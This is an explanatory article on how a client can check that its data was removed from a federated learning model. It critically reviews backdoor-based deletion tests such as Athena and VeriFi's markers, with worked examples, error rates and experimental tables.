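# Verifying that a client's data was removed from a federated learning model

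## Federated learning, unlearning and what there is to verify

Federated learning, which dates from 2017, trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties who do not want to hand it over. Hospitals can use it to build a shared model for reading scans, and phone makers can use it to improve a keyboard's next-word suggestions. Each participant, or client, keeps its records on its own machines, uses them to compute changes to the model, and sends only those changes to a central server. The server combines all the clients' changes into a shared global model and sends it back to them for another round.

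Clients may also leave, as when a hospital quits its consortium or a user invokes the legal right to erasure. Stopping new updates is not enough then, because the old ones have already shaped the model. Federated unlearning aims to remove a client's contribution from the model. Federated learning has no built-in support for such requests (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*), so researchers have had to invent methods. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) counted 52 publications on the subject up to May 2024.

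Most of those publications are about how to unlearn. But the client that asked for the removal cannot see how the server builds the resulting model, and it may never see the data of the other clients that help build it.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe is federated averaging. A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, written $w$. The server starts with some initial $w^0$ and then repeats the same round many times. It picks $K$ clients at random and sends them the current model $w^t$. Each client $k$ calculates a gradient $g_k$, which gives the direction in which the model's average error on that client's own records rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a step the opposite way:

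$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad g_k = \nabla F_k(w^t)$$

Here $F_k$ is the average error over client $k$'s records and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (In practice clients often take several steps of their own before they report, and the server often gives more weight to clients with more data. Neither changes anything below.)

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, $w$, and three clients, A, B and C. Each client's error is half the average squared distance between $w$ and its data points, so its gradient is $w$ minus the mean of its data. The means are 2 for A, 4 for B and 18 for C. The server starts at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$.

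In the first round the clients send −2, −4 and −18. The average is −8, and the model moves from 0 to 4. In the second round the clients calculate their gradients at 4 and send 2, 0 and −14. The average is −4, and the model moves to 6.

Now suppose C leaves. Deleting C's files, which never left C's machines, doesn't change the model's value of 6. Suppose the server goes back one round and drops C's last update. A and B's updates then move the model from 4 to 3.5. If C had never taken part, A and B would have moved the model to 1.5 in the first round and 2.25 in the second. The 3.5 is too high because the second round started from 4, a value C had helped to produce.

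A more thorough server might have kept every update it received and remove all of C's. The first round then gives 1.5, as it should, but the second gives 1, which is too low. A and B's stored updates for that round, 2 and 0, push the model down because A and B calculated them at a point that C had pulled above most of their data. If they had calculated them at 1.5, their updates would have pushed the model up.

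| What the server does about C | Model after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Drops C's last update | 3.5 |
| Strikes out all of C's stored updates | 1 |
| Trains again from the start with A and B only | 2.25 |

So C's influence is present in updates that C never sent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call this knowledge permeation in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*. The server mixes each client's contribution into the global model, every client trains that model further, and after a few rounds the contribution has reached every client. C cannot repair this alone either. It could unlearn its data locally and send the server a corrected update, but Jeong and colleagues note that plain averaging makes the effect trivial. In a round with a hundred clients, C's correction has one hundredth of the total weight.

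In the toy example, C's influence fades on its own if A and B keep training, because a single value, 3, is best for the two together and each round halves the remaining distance to it. A neural network can settle at many different points, and where it settles depends on the path training took, so further training without C is not guaranteed to remove C's influence.

### The retrained model as the standard

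The 2.25 in the last row represents the retrained model, which is the standard of comparison throughout this field. The remaining clients train this model from scratch without the departing client's data. Unlearning aims to produce an equivalent model with less work. Jeong and colleagues write this aim as $w_{un} \simeq w_{re}$, meaning the unlearned model roughly equals the retrained one.

"Roughly equal" needs a careful definition because there is no single retrained model. The server draws clients at random each round and each client shuffles its records, so an honest server that retrains twice gets two different lists of parameters. Unlearning therefore has to match the whole distribution of models that retraining might produce. Exact unlearning matches this distribution exactly, usually by training several sub-models in advance on separate parts of the federation, so that when a client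 leaves, the server has to retrain only one of them. This takes extra storage and computation, and it tends to restrict the method to simpler models.

Approximate unlearning aims to produce a model close to the one that retraining without the client would give. Some methods rebuild the model from stored updates and try to correct for the distortion described in the toy example. Others run training in reverse on the departing client's data to increase the model's error on it, then run a few ordinary training rounds to restore performance on the remaining data. These methods take less work than retraining, but how close they come usually has to be tested by experiment.

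Certified unlearning puts a mathematical bound on the distance. The common form borrows from differential privacy, the theory of how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Let $U$ be the model that the unlearning algorithm produces and $R$ the retrained model, both random. The algorithm is certified with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

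$$P[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, any result of any test on the model is at most about 1.105 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the other way round. No test could then reliably tell the two apart, which is about as strong a promise as a departing client could hope for. One route to such a bound is to add random noise to the unlearned model, enough to drown the remaining difference.

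The trouble is the range of models for which anyone has proved it. Ruinan Jin and colleagues, in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (2023), observe that most federated methods for deep neural networks have no theoretical certification, because the models are nonlinear and hard to analyse. (The word "certified" also has a looser use. When Liu and colleagues list "certified removal" among the targets of federated unlearning, they mean removal that the party who asked for it can check, with no bound implied.)

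In a working federation, nobody has a retrained model to compare with. Making one means bringing back all the remaining clients, and by then some will have dropped out while others joined. A server that had a retrained model would simply release it. Any practical check therefore has to guess how a retrained model would have behaved.

How good the guess can be depends partly on how the clients' data differ. Researchers call client data non-identical (or "non-IID") when the clients' records come from different distributions, as when one hospital sees mostly children. Suppose C's mean had been 3 instead of 18. The model would then go to 1.5 and 2.25 with or without C, so no test of its behaviour could show whether the server had removed C, but C would also have left no effect to remove. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) similarly argues that unlearning should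 remove what the model memorised from the departing data alone and keep the patterns that the remaining data also support. Using the retrained model as the standard already implies this. If a client finds that the global model still handles its records well, this doesn't prove that the server failed to remove its data, since the other clients may hold similar records.

Only about half of the studies that Jeong and colleagues surveyed simulated non-identical data. The most common method was to divide the classes among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, in which a larger parameter $\alpha$ makes the clients' data more alike. The studies used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5, and nobody knows which resembles a real federation. A check that works where each client holds one or two classes may well fail where every client holds some of every class.

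Verification also depends on how the server combines updates. With plain averaging, one extreme update can move the model a long way. Robust aggregation rules are meant to prevent this. Krum excludes the updates that deviate most from the rest, Trimmed-Mean cuts off a fixed percentage of extremes before averaging, and Median takes the middle value. With the median, the first-round updates −2, −4 and −18 give −4, and the model moves to 2 instead of the 4 that plain averaging gives. The server uses such rules against faulty or malicious clients, but an honest client also has to send something unusual if it wants to leave a trace in the model and later check that the trace is gone. More than 90 per cent of the studies in the survey relied on federated averaging, so there is little evidence on how well checks work under robust rules.

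### Completeness and correctness

When a server claims to have unlearned client C, it could mean that no influence of C's data remains in the model (completeness) or that the server carried out the agreed unlearning procedure as specified (correctness).

Correctness and completeness do not imply each other. If the federation has agreed that unlearning means removing a client's stored updates, and the server does exactly that, the result is 1. This is correct but not complete, since retraining would have given 2.25. If the server instead ignores the agreed procedure and quietly retrains with A and B, the result is complete but not correct. C would have little to complain about in the second case, which suggests that C wants completeness and that correctness matters mostly as a route to it. Liu and colleagues ask for both without separating them. In one place they want to verify that the unlearning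 process ran in accordance with the request, and in another that the data's impact on the model has gone.

There is a similar gap between a guarantee about an algorithm and evidence that the server ran it. The bound in certified unlearning is a theorem that holds for every run meeting its assumptions, but C cannot tell from it whether the server ran the algorithm or only claimed to. A cryptographic proof of execution can establish that a particular program ran on particular inputs, but not that the program removes C's influence. A client that has both, for the same algorithm and the same run, can conclude that removal from the model is complete up to the stated bound. If the method is uncertified, a proof of execution shows only that the server followed it.

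The client can instead test the finished model directly for leftover influence, without needing to know what the server did. However, a test detects only the kind of influence it looks for, and only with some probability.

Completeness, as defined here, is a property of the new model only. A server that has unlearned C perfectly may still have a copy of the old global model, and if its method rebuilds models from history, it may also have C's old updates.

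### Who can see what

Jeong and colleagues tabulate what each party has available when it performs the unlearning. The first three rows below follow their table, and the auditor row is an addition.

| Party | Global model | Its own updates | All clients' updates | The data to be forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | yes | has none | yes | no |
| Departing client | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Remaining clients | yes | yes | no | no |
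| Outside auditor | if given | has none | if given | if given |

The table somewhat overstates what a departing client can use for verification. Its "yes" under the global model applies only while the client is still a member. After leaving, the client depends on the server to send it the new model or answer queries to that model, and has to trust that this is the same model everyone else is using. Many methods require the departing client to do part of the unlearning itself, but even then the server decides what goes into the global model.

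The table also lacks a column for the remaining clients' data, which retraining would need. Each remaining client holds its own share and nobody holds all of it, so no single party can calculate the retrained model. The departing client has the strongest reason to want that model, but it holds none of the remaining clients' data. An auditor could in principle collect the data, but the clients joined a federation to avoid handing over raw data.

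Jeong and colleagues discuss verification itself only briefly in their survey. According to the caption of their unlearning workflow diagram, the requesting client completes the process by using evaluation metrics to verify the elimination. In discussing data leakage, they remark that only the target client can assure proper unlearning. They warn that if the client has already left, or if someone else does the unlearning, it may be incomplete and traces of that client's data may remain. Their June 2024 text ends with nine research gaps, none of which has verification as its heading. Liu and colleagues compare six surveys, including their own, and credit only their own with covering who verifies. This is a self-assessment, but it seems fair with respect to Jeong and colleagues' survey.

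The caption is also hard to reconcile with what the survey reports about metrics. Researchers judge unlearning indirectly, by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy, parameters or resistance to attacks with those of a retrained model, and they have no agreed benchmark. An experimenter can make this comparison because they train both models, but a departing client has only the unlearned one.

The client can still measure the new global model's accuracy on its own records, but it learns almost nothing from a score of 80 per cent without knowing whether a retrained model would have scored 80 or 60. A better test would use a behaviour whose rate in a retrained model the client can predict without training one. A backdoor, a planted link between a trigger pattern and a chosen output, comes close, because nothing in particular would make a model respond to a trigger that was never in its training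 data. However, Jeong and colleagues caution that simple backdoors fade with further training even if no one unlearns them.

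## A backdoor test with stated error rates: Athena

Sommer, Song and colleagues turned the backdoor check into a statistical test whose error rates the user can calculate. They published it in *Athena* (2022), following an earlier version, *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020). They designed the test for a single company rather than a federation. Users upload their data, the company trains a model on all of it, and a user who queries the model sees only the label it returns.

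### From planting to querying

Users who want to check whether their data was deleted have to act before training. Each one picks a private trigger and a target label at random. The trigger is four pixels set to a fixed value in small images, or four words that replace four of the last fifteen in news articles. The user adds the trigger to a share of their samples, changes the labels of those samples to the target, and uploads them with the rest. The company and the other users don't have to change anything.

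Once the model is available, the user adds the trigger to fresh samples and counts how often the model returns the target label. This gives $p$, the success rate to expect if the company keeps the data. The user also needs $q$, the rate for a model that never trained on the trigger. They can get it by querying the model before they upload anything, or by later trying a second trigger they never planted. With ten classes, $q$ should be about 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

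Then the user asks for deletion, waits for the company to say it has complied, and queries the model again with $n$ triggered samples.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

Let $K$ be the number of those $n$ queries that return the target label. Under the hypothesis $H_0$ the company deleted the data, and under $H_1$ it kept them. If the queries are independent, $K$ follows a binomial distribution, with success rate $q$ under $H_0$ and $p$ under $H_1$. The user fixes a cutoff $c$ and accuses the company if $K$ reaches it. The two possible errors then have these probabilities:

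$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, in which the user accuses a company that did delete the data, and $\beta$ is the chance of a false acceptance, in which the check passes although the data's influence remains. A higher cutoff makes false alarms rarer and false acceptances more common. To reduce both, the user has to send more queries or plant a more reliable trigger. Sommer and colleagues set a limit on $\alpha$, usually 0.001, take the lowest cutoff that respects it, and report the resulting $\beta$. (Their printed formula puts the cutoff one success lower, which would let false alarms slightly exceed the limit. Their published error rates for at least two datasets fit the stricter cutoff described here.)

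Suppose the trigger succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the company keeps the data and 10 per cent if it deletes them. The user sends 20 queries and accuses the company of keeping the data if 8 or more succeed. On average, 16 succeed if the company kept the data and 2 if it deleted them, so 8 is far from both. The chance of a false alarm is about 0.04 per cent and that of a false acceptance about 0.002 per cent.

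Now keep the 20 queries, the cutoff and the 10 per cent, and let the trigger be less reliable. The chance of a false alarm stays the same, but the chance of a false acceptance climbs quickly:

| Trigger success with the data still in the model | Chance of false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.002% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 99.96% |

In the last row, the model never learned the trigger. The check passes 99.96 per cent of the time whatever the company does, so a user who looked only at the final count would conclude that the company had deleted the data. In any check for leftover influence, with or without a backdoor, finding no trace is evidence of deletion only if the same test found a trace before deletion.

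Sommer and colleagues ran into the problem themselves when they trained a digit classifier with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 2$). Ten users who shared one trigger saw it succeed 10.8 per cent of the time, against roughly 10 per cent for a trigger the model had never trained on, and $\beta$ was 1. They needed 30 users with the same trigger to bring $\beta$ down to 1.4 per cent. (Differential privacy also limits how much any one user can influence the model, so there was less to delete in the first place.)

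The earlier result also has to be precise and recent. A user who sees 16 successes in 20 queries will estimate $p$ at 80 per cent, but a trigger with a true rate of 60 per cent does at least that well in about one test in twenty. At 60 per cent, the chance of a false acceptance is already 2.1 per cent. Sommer and colleagues therefore suggest using a low estimate of $p$ and a high estimate of $q$ in the calculation.

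A trigger that worked a year ago may have faded since then without any deletion. In the one experiment on this, four more passes of training on new images, a tenth as many as in the original training set, barely weakened the triggers. That is little retraining compared with what a constantly retrained service does, and the paper recommends checking close to the deletion request.

### Results on six datasets

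In the main experiments, 5 per cent of users each marked half of their samples, each user sent 30 queries, and $\alpha$ was limited to 0.001.

| Dataset | Classes | Users | $p$ (kept) | $q$ (deleted) | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1,000 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 10 | 3,383 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 10 | 500 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
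| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 500 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 580 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20News (newsgroup messages) | 20 | 100 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Here too, a single party trained the model on pooled data, although the F in FEMNIST stands for "federated". The marks lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary samples by at most 0.6 percentage points. When Sommer and colleagues replaced the triggers with membership inference, which uses the model's confidence to infer whether a record was in its training data, $\beta$ was between 71.5 and 99.8 per cent at the same $\alpha$.

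The values of $\beta$ in the table are much too optimistic for an individual user to rely on, because they come from putting the average $p$ and the average $q$ into the formula, and individual users differ. A few "deleted" users still saw their trigger succeed most of the time, probably because someone whose data remained had a similar trigger and the same target label. On EMNIST, two triggers that share three of their four pixels interfere with each other. Testing a second, unplanted trigger wouldn't reveal this, since the interference affects only the planted one.

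When each user relied on their own measured rates, the chance of a false acceptance ranged from 0.04 per cent on ImageNet to 8.1 per cent on AG News. On EMNIST it was 2.1 per cent, about twenty orders of magnitude above the figure in the table. When three users pooled their results, it was no higher than 0.04 per cent on any dataset. The test therefore suits the paper's intended application, in which a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission recruits users to test a company, better than it suits one person acting alone.

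For five of the datasets, Sommer and colleagues set aside a fifth of the users before training and treated them as the deleted ones. For ImageNet, they tried new triggers on test images. They didn't run an unlearning method in either case, so their $q$ describes a retrained model. That is the right standard, but the experiments don't show how the test behaves when a provider uses an approximate unlearning method, which would take less computation than retraining.

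### When the provider deletes only partly

Approximate unlearning can leave a model somewhere between "kept" and "deleted". Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimated from below how large the $\varepsilon$ of certified unlearning must be for various methods, using a hypothesis test with a controlled false-alarm rate. Certified methods gave very small values. Methods without a proof, such as further training on the remaining data alone, often gave values above 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 allows the probability of a test result to differ from retraining by a factor of more than 10²¹. (This audit requires running training and unlearning many times over, so it is a tool for whoever has the algorithm, and a user outside the company couldn't carry it out. These experiments weren't federated either.)

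An honest provider with a weak unlearning method could therefore fail Athena's check. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that how well they removed planted backdoors and mislabelled data varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. If an honest provider fails for this reason, the result isn't a false alarm as defined here, since a trace does remain. But the user can't tell from the count whether the provider ignored the request or tried and failed.

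 with exact unlearning, a user's marked and genuine samples leave the training set together, but an approximate method may erase the trigger and leave the influence of the genuine samples behind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, tracked both during approximate unlearning on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits. When the trigger's success reached 0 per cent, the model still classified about 80 per cent of the user's genuine samples correctly. They conclude that a vanished trigger vouches only for the marked samples.

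This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy on test data, which the model had never trained on, was also around 80 per cent at that point. The experiment still shows that the trigger and the ordinary data respond to unlearning at different speeds, which undermines the inference from one to the other.

A backdoor check may not help a user who wants only some samples deleted. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related check called MIB by removing several genuine samples, but none of the marked ones, and retraining. The trigger still succeeded 100 per cent of the time on MNIST and CIFAR10, as expected with the marked samples still in the training data, so the check could not verify that the genuine samples had been deleted. This limitation matters less for a client that leaves a federation and wants all its data removed.

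### When the provider finds the triggers

A provider that recognises the marked samples can discard them and keep the rest. Sommer and colleagues tried three standard backdoor defences on CIFAR10. Neural Cleanse reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to give correct labels when those triggers are present. Neural Attention Distillation retrains the model using a copy tuned on clean samples. These two lowered $p$ from 96 to about 75 per cent. SPECTRE, which removes statistical outliers from the training samples before training, lowered it to 59 per cent. Even then $\beta$, calculated from average rates, was only 0.028 per cent.

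However, SPECTRE usually caught 40 to 60 per cent of the marked samples, and a somewhat better defence would defeat the test. In a simulation that removed half of the marked samples at random, $p$ was still 81 per cent and $\beta$ was negligible. With 70 per cent removed, $p$ fell to 25 per cent and $\beta$ rose to 80 per cent.

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes Athena as robust against state-of-the-art defences and adaptive server behaviour, but Athena's experiments don't fully support this. They covered general-purpose defences that weaken the trigger before anyone requests deletion, so a user who measures $p$ first would notice. A provider could instead wait for the deletion request, which tells it whose samples to inspect, and remove only the trigger. The user would then see the backdoor work before the request and fail afterwards, as if the data had been deleted.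 Later work on dishonest providers examines this kind of cheating.

The provider must also not know who is querying, or it could answer each departing user from a separate model that excludes only that user's data. Sommer and colleagues propose querying through an anonymous communication network such as Tor.

### When the user can't alter the data

Athena requires users to give false labels to part of their own data before they know whether they will want to leave. Wang and colleagues object in *TAPE* that users are unlikely to foresee which samples they will want deleted. Someone with only a handful of photographs in the training set also has too few samples to run the test alone. On EMNIST, a single user with 50 marked samples got a trigger success of 48 per cent and a $\beta$ of 3 per cent, while 100 marked samples raised the success to 78 per cent and made $\beta$ negligible.

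A federated client is better placed in this respect because it holds its own data and does its own training. But its marks have to survive averaging with other clients' updates, and a robust aggregation rule may discard them.

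## Marking data before leaving: VeriFi

A federated client can wait to mark the shared model until it has decided to leave. Gao, Ma and colleagues built a verification scheme on this idea and tested it in simulated federations (*VERIFI*, 2022; journal version *VeriFi*, 2024). The departing client trains a marker into the global model, asks the server to unlearn its data, and stays for a while to see whether the marker disappears.

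Ng and colleagues write that VeriFi lets verifiers confirm deletion without learning anything about the other clients. Three years after VeriFi, however, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) still find in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that clients have no reliable way to verify that their data's influence is gone. A client can draw conclusions about its data from the marker only if the two leave the model together.

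### From notice to departure

VeriFi divides training into two stages. In the early "free stage", the model is still changing quickly and clients can leave without any unlearning. Gao and colleagues justify this by arguing that the next round of training often overwrites what the model memorised in previous rounds. The second stage begins when the model has roughly converged, which the server can judge from how stable the combined updates have become. From then on, a departure goes like this:

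1. The client notifies the server that it wants to leave.
2. The client trains its local model on the markers, uploads the marked update, and tells the server that marking is complete.
3. The server applies its unlearning method, which takes one round or several.
4. The client keeps downloading the global model and measures how it behaves on the markers.
5. At an agreed round, the client leaves. If the measurement has changed by at least a threshold $\delta$ since marking, the client leaves "with assured privacy". If not, it leaves "with distrust".

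The client doesn't have to tell the server what the markers are, but it has to stay in the federation while it checks whether its data was removed. More rounds of checking make the client surer of the result. They also let it download newer models than it is entitled to, which may be unfair to the other participants, so the federation has to agree on the number of rounds.

Gao and colleagues assume a trusted server that has an unlearning method in place. Such a server will run the method it promised, so the client's check mostly tests whether the method works.

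VeriFi also gives no value for $\delta$ and, unlike Athena, no error rates. A client that sees the loss on its markers (the model's error on them) rise by 11 can't tell how often ordinary training would produce the same rise.

### Five kinds of marker

A client's ordinary records make poor markers because other clients probably hold similar ones, so the model will handle them well whether or not the client's data was removed. Gao and colleagues therefore designed two markers around the client's most difficult records, which are more likely to be unique to that client.

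The first is erroneous memory, made from records that the model misclassifies. The client takes the 10 per cent of its records with the highest loss and keeps only those in the most common class among them. It then relabels them all with the wrong label that the local model most often predicts for them. In one MNIST example, the markers are badly written sevens that the model mostly classifies as twos, so the client relabels them as twos. The client trains its local model on the markers and the rest of its data until the loss on the markers is low, then uploads the result. If unlearning works, the loss on the markers should rise again.

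In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 500 images per client, the first step leaves 50 images and the second leaves between 5 and 50, so the verdict depends entirely on the few images left after the second step.

The second is forgettable memory, which uses records that are hard in a different way. The model learns them in one round and forgets them in another. The client tracks the loss on each of its records over several rounds and picks the 10 per cent whose loss varies most. It trains the local model on these, with their labels unchanged, until their loss settles, then uploads the model. The global model's loss on them should then be fairly steady too, and should start to vary again after unlearning.

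The remaining three markers use techniques that were first developed for other purposes. Gao and colleagues took the backdoor method from Sommer and colleagues and use a 5 × 5 pixel square as the trigger. Model embedding is a watermarking technique for proving who owns a model. The client trains a 64-bit string into the parameters of one layer and later counts how many of the bits it can still read. A boundary fingerprint uses images that the client has altered slightly until the model can barely decide between two classes. The client trains the local model to classify these images correctly, and after unlearning the model should get them wrong again.

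Gao and colleagues call their own two markers non-invasive, because they need no outside data and no control over the global model's training. Liu and colleagues go further and write that VeriFi's methods work without modifying the data itself. For erroneous memory this is true of the images but not of the labels, which the client deliberately falsifies. The effect on the model isn't negligible either. In the tests on CIFAR-10, both "non-invasive" markers reduced the global model's final accuracy by more than any of the other three did:

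| Marker | What the client measures | Time (seconds) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous memory | Loss on the relabelled records | 99.6 | −2.82 |
| Forgettable memory | Variance of the loss | 10.3 | −2.73 |
| Backdoor | Accuracy on images with the trigger | 263.5 | −0.53 |
| Model embedding | Share of bits that match | 90.2 | −1.64 |
| Boundary fingerprint | Accuracy on the altered images | 142.1 | −1.54 |

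A loss of almost 3 points is a lot for the remaining clients to accept when one client leaves. Gao and colleagues consider it tolerable, but they studied only one departure at a time.

Erroneous memory also lacks a backdoor's predictable baseline. For example, the client relabelled the sevens as "two" because the model already tended to predict that label, and a model retrained without them might well do the same. Its loss on the markers would then be low, and the client would leave with distrust even though the server had correctly removed its data. The client can't set a sensible threshold without knowing the retrained model's loss on the markers.

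### Seven unlearning methods in a simulated federation

The experiments used seven datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, spoken commands, skin lesions, chest X-rays, and small selections of faces and ImageNet photographs. Each federation had 100 clients with equal shares of the training data, and 10 took part in each round. In the standard schedule for CIFAR-10, unlearning became available at round 40, the client marked data at round 110, the server unlearned the client's data at round 120, and training ended at round 200.

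Gao and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods. The costs below are again for CIFAR-10.

| Unlearning method | What the server does | Time (seconds) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the client | 8,158 | −4.17 |
| Retraining from a breakpoint | Starts again from a stored intermediate model | 930 | +0.18 |
| Calibrated subtraction | Subtracts the client's updates, corrected with the help of other clients' past updates | 1,516 | −0.82 |
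| Generated subtraction | Subtracts updates that a trained generator produces | 186 | −0.80 |
| Individual subtraction | Subtracts the client's own stored updates | 38 | +0.13 |
| Added noise | Blurs the client's update with noise | 17 | −6.26 |
| Scale-to-unlearn | Shrinks the client's update and strengthens the others | 22 | +0.05 |

VeriFi introduces scale-to-unlearn, which is about as fast as adding noise and leaves accuracy almost unchanged. It recommends combining this method with erroneous-memory markers.

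Gao and colleagues first tested whether unlearning is necessary, or whether the influence of a client's data fades naturally after the client leaves. On CIFAR-10, the final model classified 85 per cent of the departed client's data correctly, against 87 per cent if the client had stayed. The results for chest X-rays and faces were similarly close, and for spoken commands accuracy was 2.5 points higher after the client had left. They conclude that the data still influences the model.

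That may be true, but these figures can't establish it without a retrained model for comparison, because the other 99 clients' images might be enough to reach 85 per cent. The experiment does show that a client can't count on a visible drop when it leaves.

VeriFi next tried to detect unlearning without markers, by comparing the global model's behaviour on the client's data before and after unlearning. The four metrics were accuracy, loss, an estimate of each record's influence on the model, and the distance between the model's predictions and a uniform guess. None worked for all seven unlearning methods. Retraining and added noise produced clear changes, but the other five methods were hard to detect. Membership inference failed even for retraining. Making the clients' data less alike, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.9 and 0.5, helped little.

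There is reason to think that some of the unlearning was weak, and a metric that shows no change after weak unlearning is working properly. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the lack of change to a failure of the metrics. In all three subtraction methods, the server multiplied the updates it subtracted by 0.01, which removed only about a hundredth of what the client had contributed. The experiments don't include an independent measure of how much of the client's influence each method removed, so we can't tell which of the five results were failures of the metrics.

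### Markers under averaging and under robust rules

Markers made the differences between methods visible. Erroneous memory worked best. On every dataset, it showed larger changes for retraining, breakpoint retraining, added noise and scale-to-unlearn than for the three subtraction methods. Forgettable memory couldn't properly separate breakpoint retraining and scale-to-unlearn on MNIST. Model embedding didn't detect added noise, and boundary fingerprints detected only retraining and added noise.

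On the four datasets with high-resolution images, the client couldn't get the backdoor into the global model, and accuracy on images with the trigger stayed near random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor grew weaker as the number of clients in each round rose from 2 to 10 to 20. It was also weaker when the trigger was smaller or more transparent, and when the client planted the backdoor at round 210 instead of 110. Sommer and colleagues got their triggers to work on ImageNet, but there the company trained directly on the marked images, while in a federation nine other updates dilute the marked one.

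Gao and colleagues' method of choosing the best marker is somewhat circular. They held that a valid marker should give retraining the highest score, and should give scale-to-unlearn a higher score than the subtraction methods because scale-to-unlearn also strengthens the other clients' updates. Erroneous memory met these expectations, and they then used it as evidence that scale-to-unlearn works better than subtraction.

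They also tested three of the markers under robust aggregation, which the previous experiments left out. The server unlearned by retraining, on CIFAR-10:

| Marker | Aggregation rule | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (accuracy, %) | Plain averaging | 84.8 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| | Krum | 6.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| | Median | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Model embedding (matching bits, %) | Plain averaging | 71.88 | 48.44 | 23.44 |
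| | Krum | 39.06 | 48.44 | 9.38 |
| | Median | 40.62 | 48.44 | 7.82 |
| Erroneous memory (loss) | Plain averaging | 12.3 | 28.1 | 15.8 |
| | Krum | 14.61 | 25.69 | 11.08 |
| | Median | 12.14 | 27.09 | 14.95 |

Krum and Median held the backdoor's accuracy to 6.2 and 9.8 per cent before any unlearning, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The model never learned the trigger, so, as with Athena, the backdoor's absence after deletion is not evidence that the client's data was removed.

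Model embedding did no better. A random string matches about half of the 64 bits, and under the robust rules the client could read out fewer than that. The gaps of 9.38 and 7.82 points arose because the number of matching bits rose after unlearning, from 25 or 26 to 31. They count as successes only because Gao and colleagues report the size of the change without its direction.

Under Krum, erroneous memory kept most of the gap between its loss before and after unlearning, and VeriFi describes it as reasonably robust. But it isn't clear whether the marker survived Krum or the gap would have appeared without it. The false labels are the ones the model already tended to predict, so even if Krum discarded the marked update, the loss on the relabelled records could still have been fairly low before unlearning. It would then have risen when the server restarted training. It would be useful to know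 the loss on the same records in a model that the client had never marked.

Backdoors work under plain averaging, but they can remain in the model after the client that planted them leaves. When the server didn't unlearn, the trigger still succeeded at the end of training in 58 per cent of cases on MNIST, 30 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 55 per cent on spoken commands. The subtraction methods changed almost nothing on the two image datasets, but two of them reduced the success rate on spoken commands to about 30 per cent. Anyone who knows the trigger can then make every remaining client's copy of the model misclassify an input, at least some of the time. *TruVRF* (2024) also objects to backdoor-based verification on security grounds, and adds that defences might remove the backdoor. In VeriFi's results, the aggregation rules Krum and Median did remove the leftover backdoor, but they also stop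 the client from planting one to check with.

### What a vanished marker proves

VeriFi's score measures how much the model's behaviour on the markers changes. Unlearning raises the score, but so does any other large change to the model.

Adding noise, for example, moved the parameters of the CIFAR-10 model by a distance of 334, compared with 29 for retraining and 1.6 for ordinary training with no client leaving. The model's final accuracy was 6.26 points lower even after 80 more rounds of training. By most markers, this counted as strong unlearning. A client that looks only at its markers can't distinguish a model that has forgotten its data from one that has been badly damaged. The metric based on uniform guessing has this flaw by design, because its target is a model that gives every class the same probability for a record, rather than a retrained model.

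As a simple control, the client could keep some of its records out of training and measure the model's loss on both those records and the markers. If the loss rises equally on both, the server has damaged the model in general. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

The large scores for retraining may have a similar cause. The "after" measurement comes from the round in which the server unlearns, and in that round retraining resets the model to its starting values, erasing everything it had learned. The figures for model embedding fit this explanation. After retraining, exactly 31 of the 64 bits matched under all three aggregation rules, which would be unlikely for three separately trained models but unsurprising if all three had just been reset to the same starting point. So these scores probably show how a marker responds to an untrained model, and how it would respond to a fully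 retrained one remains open.

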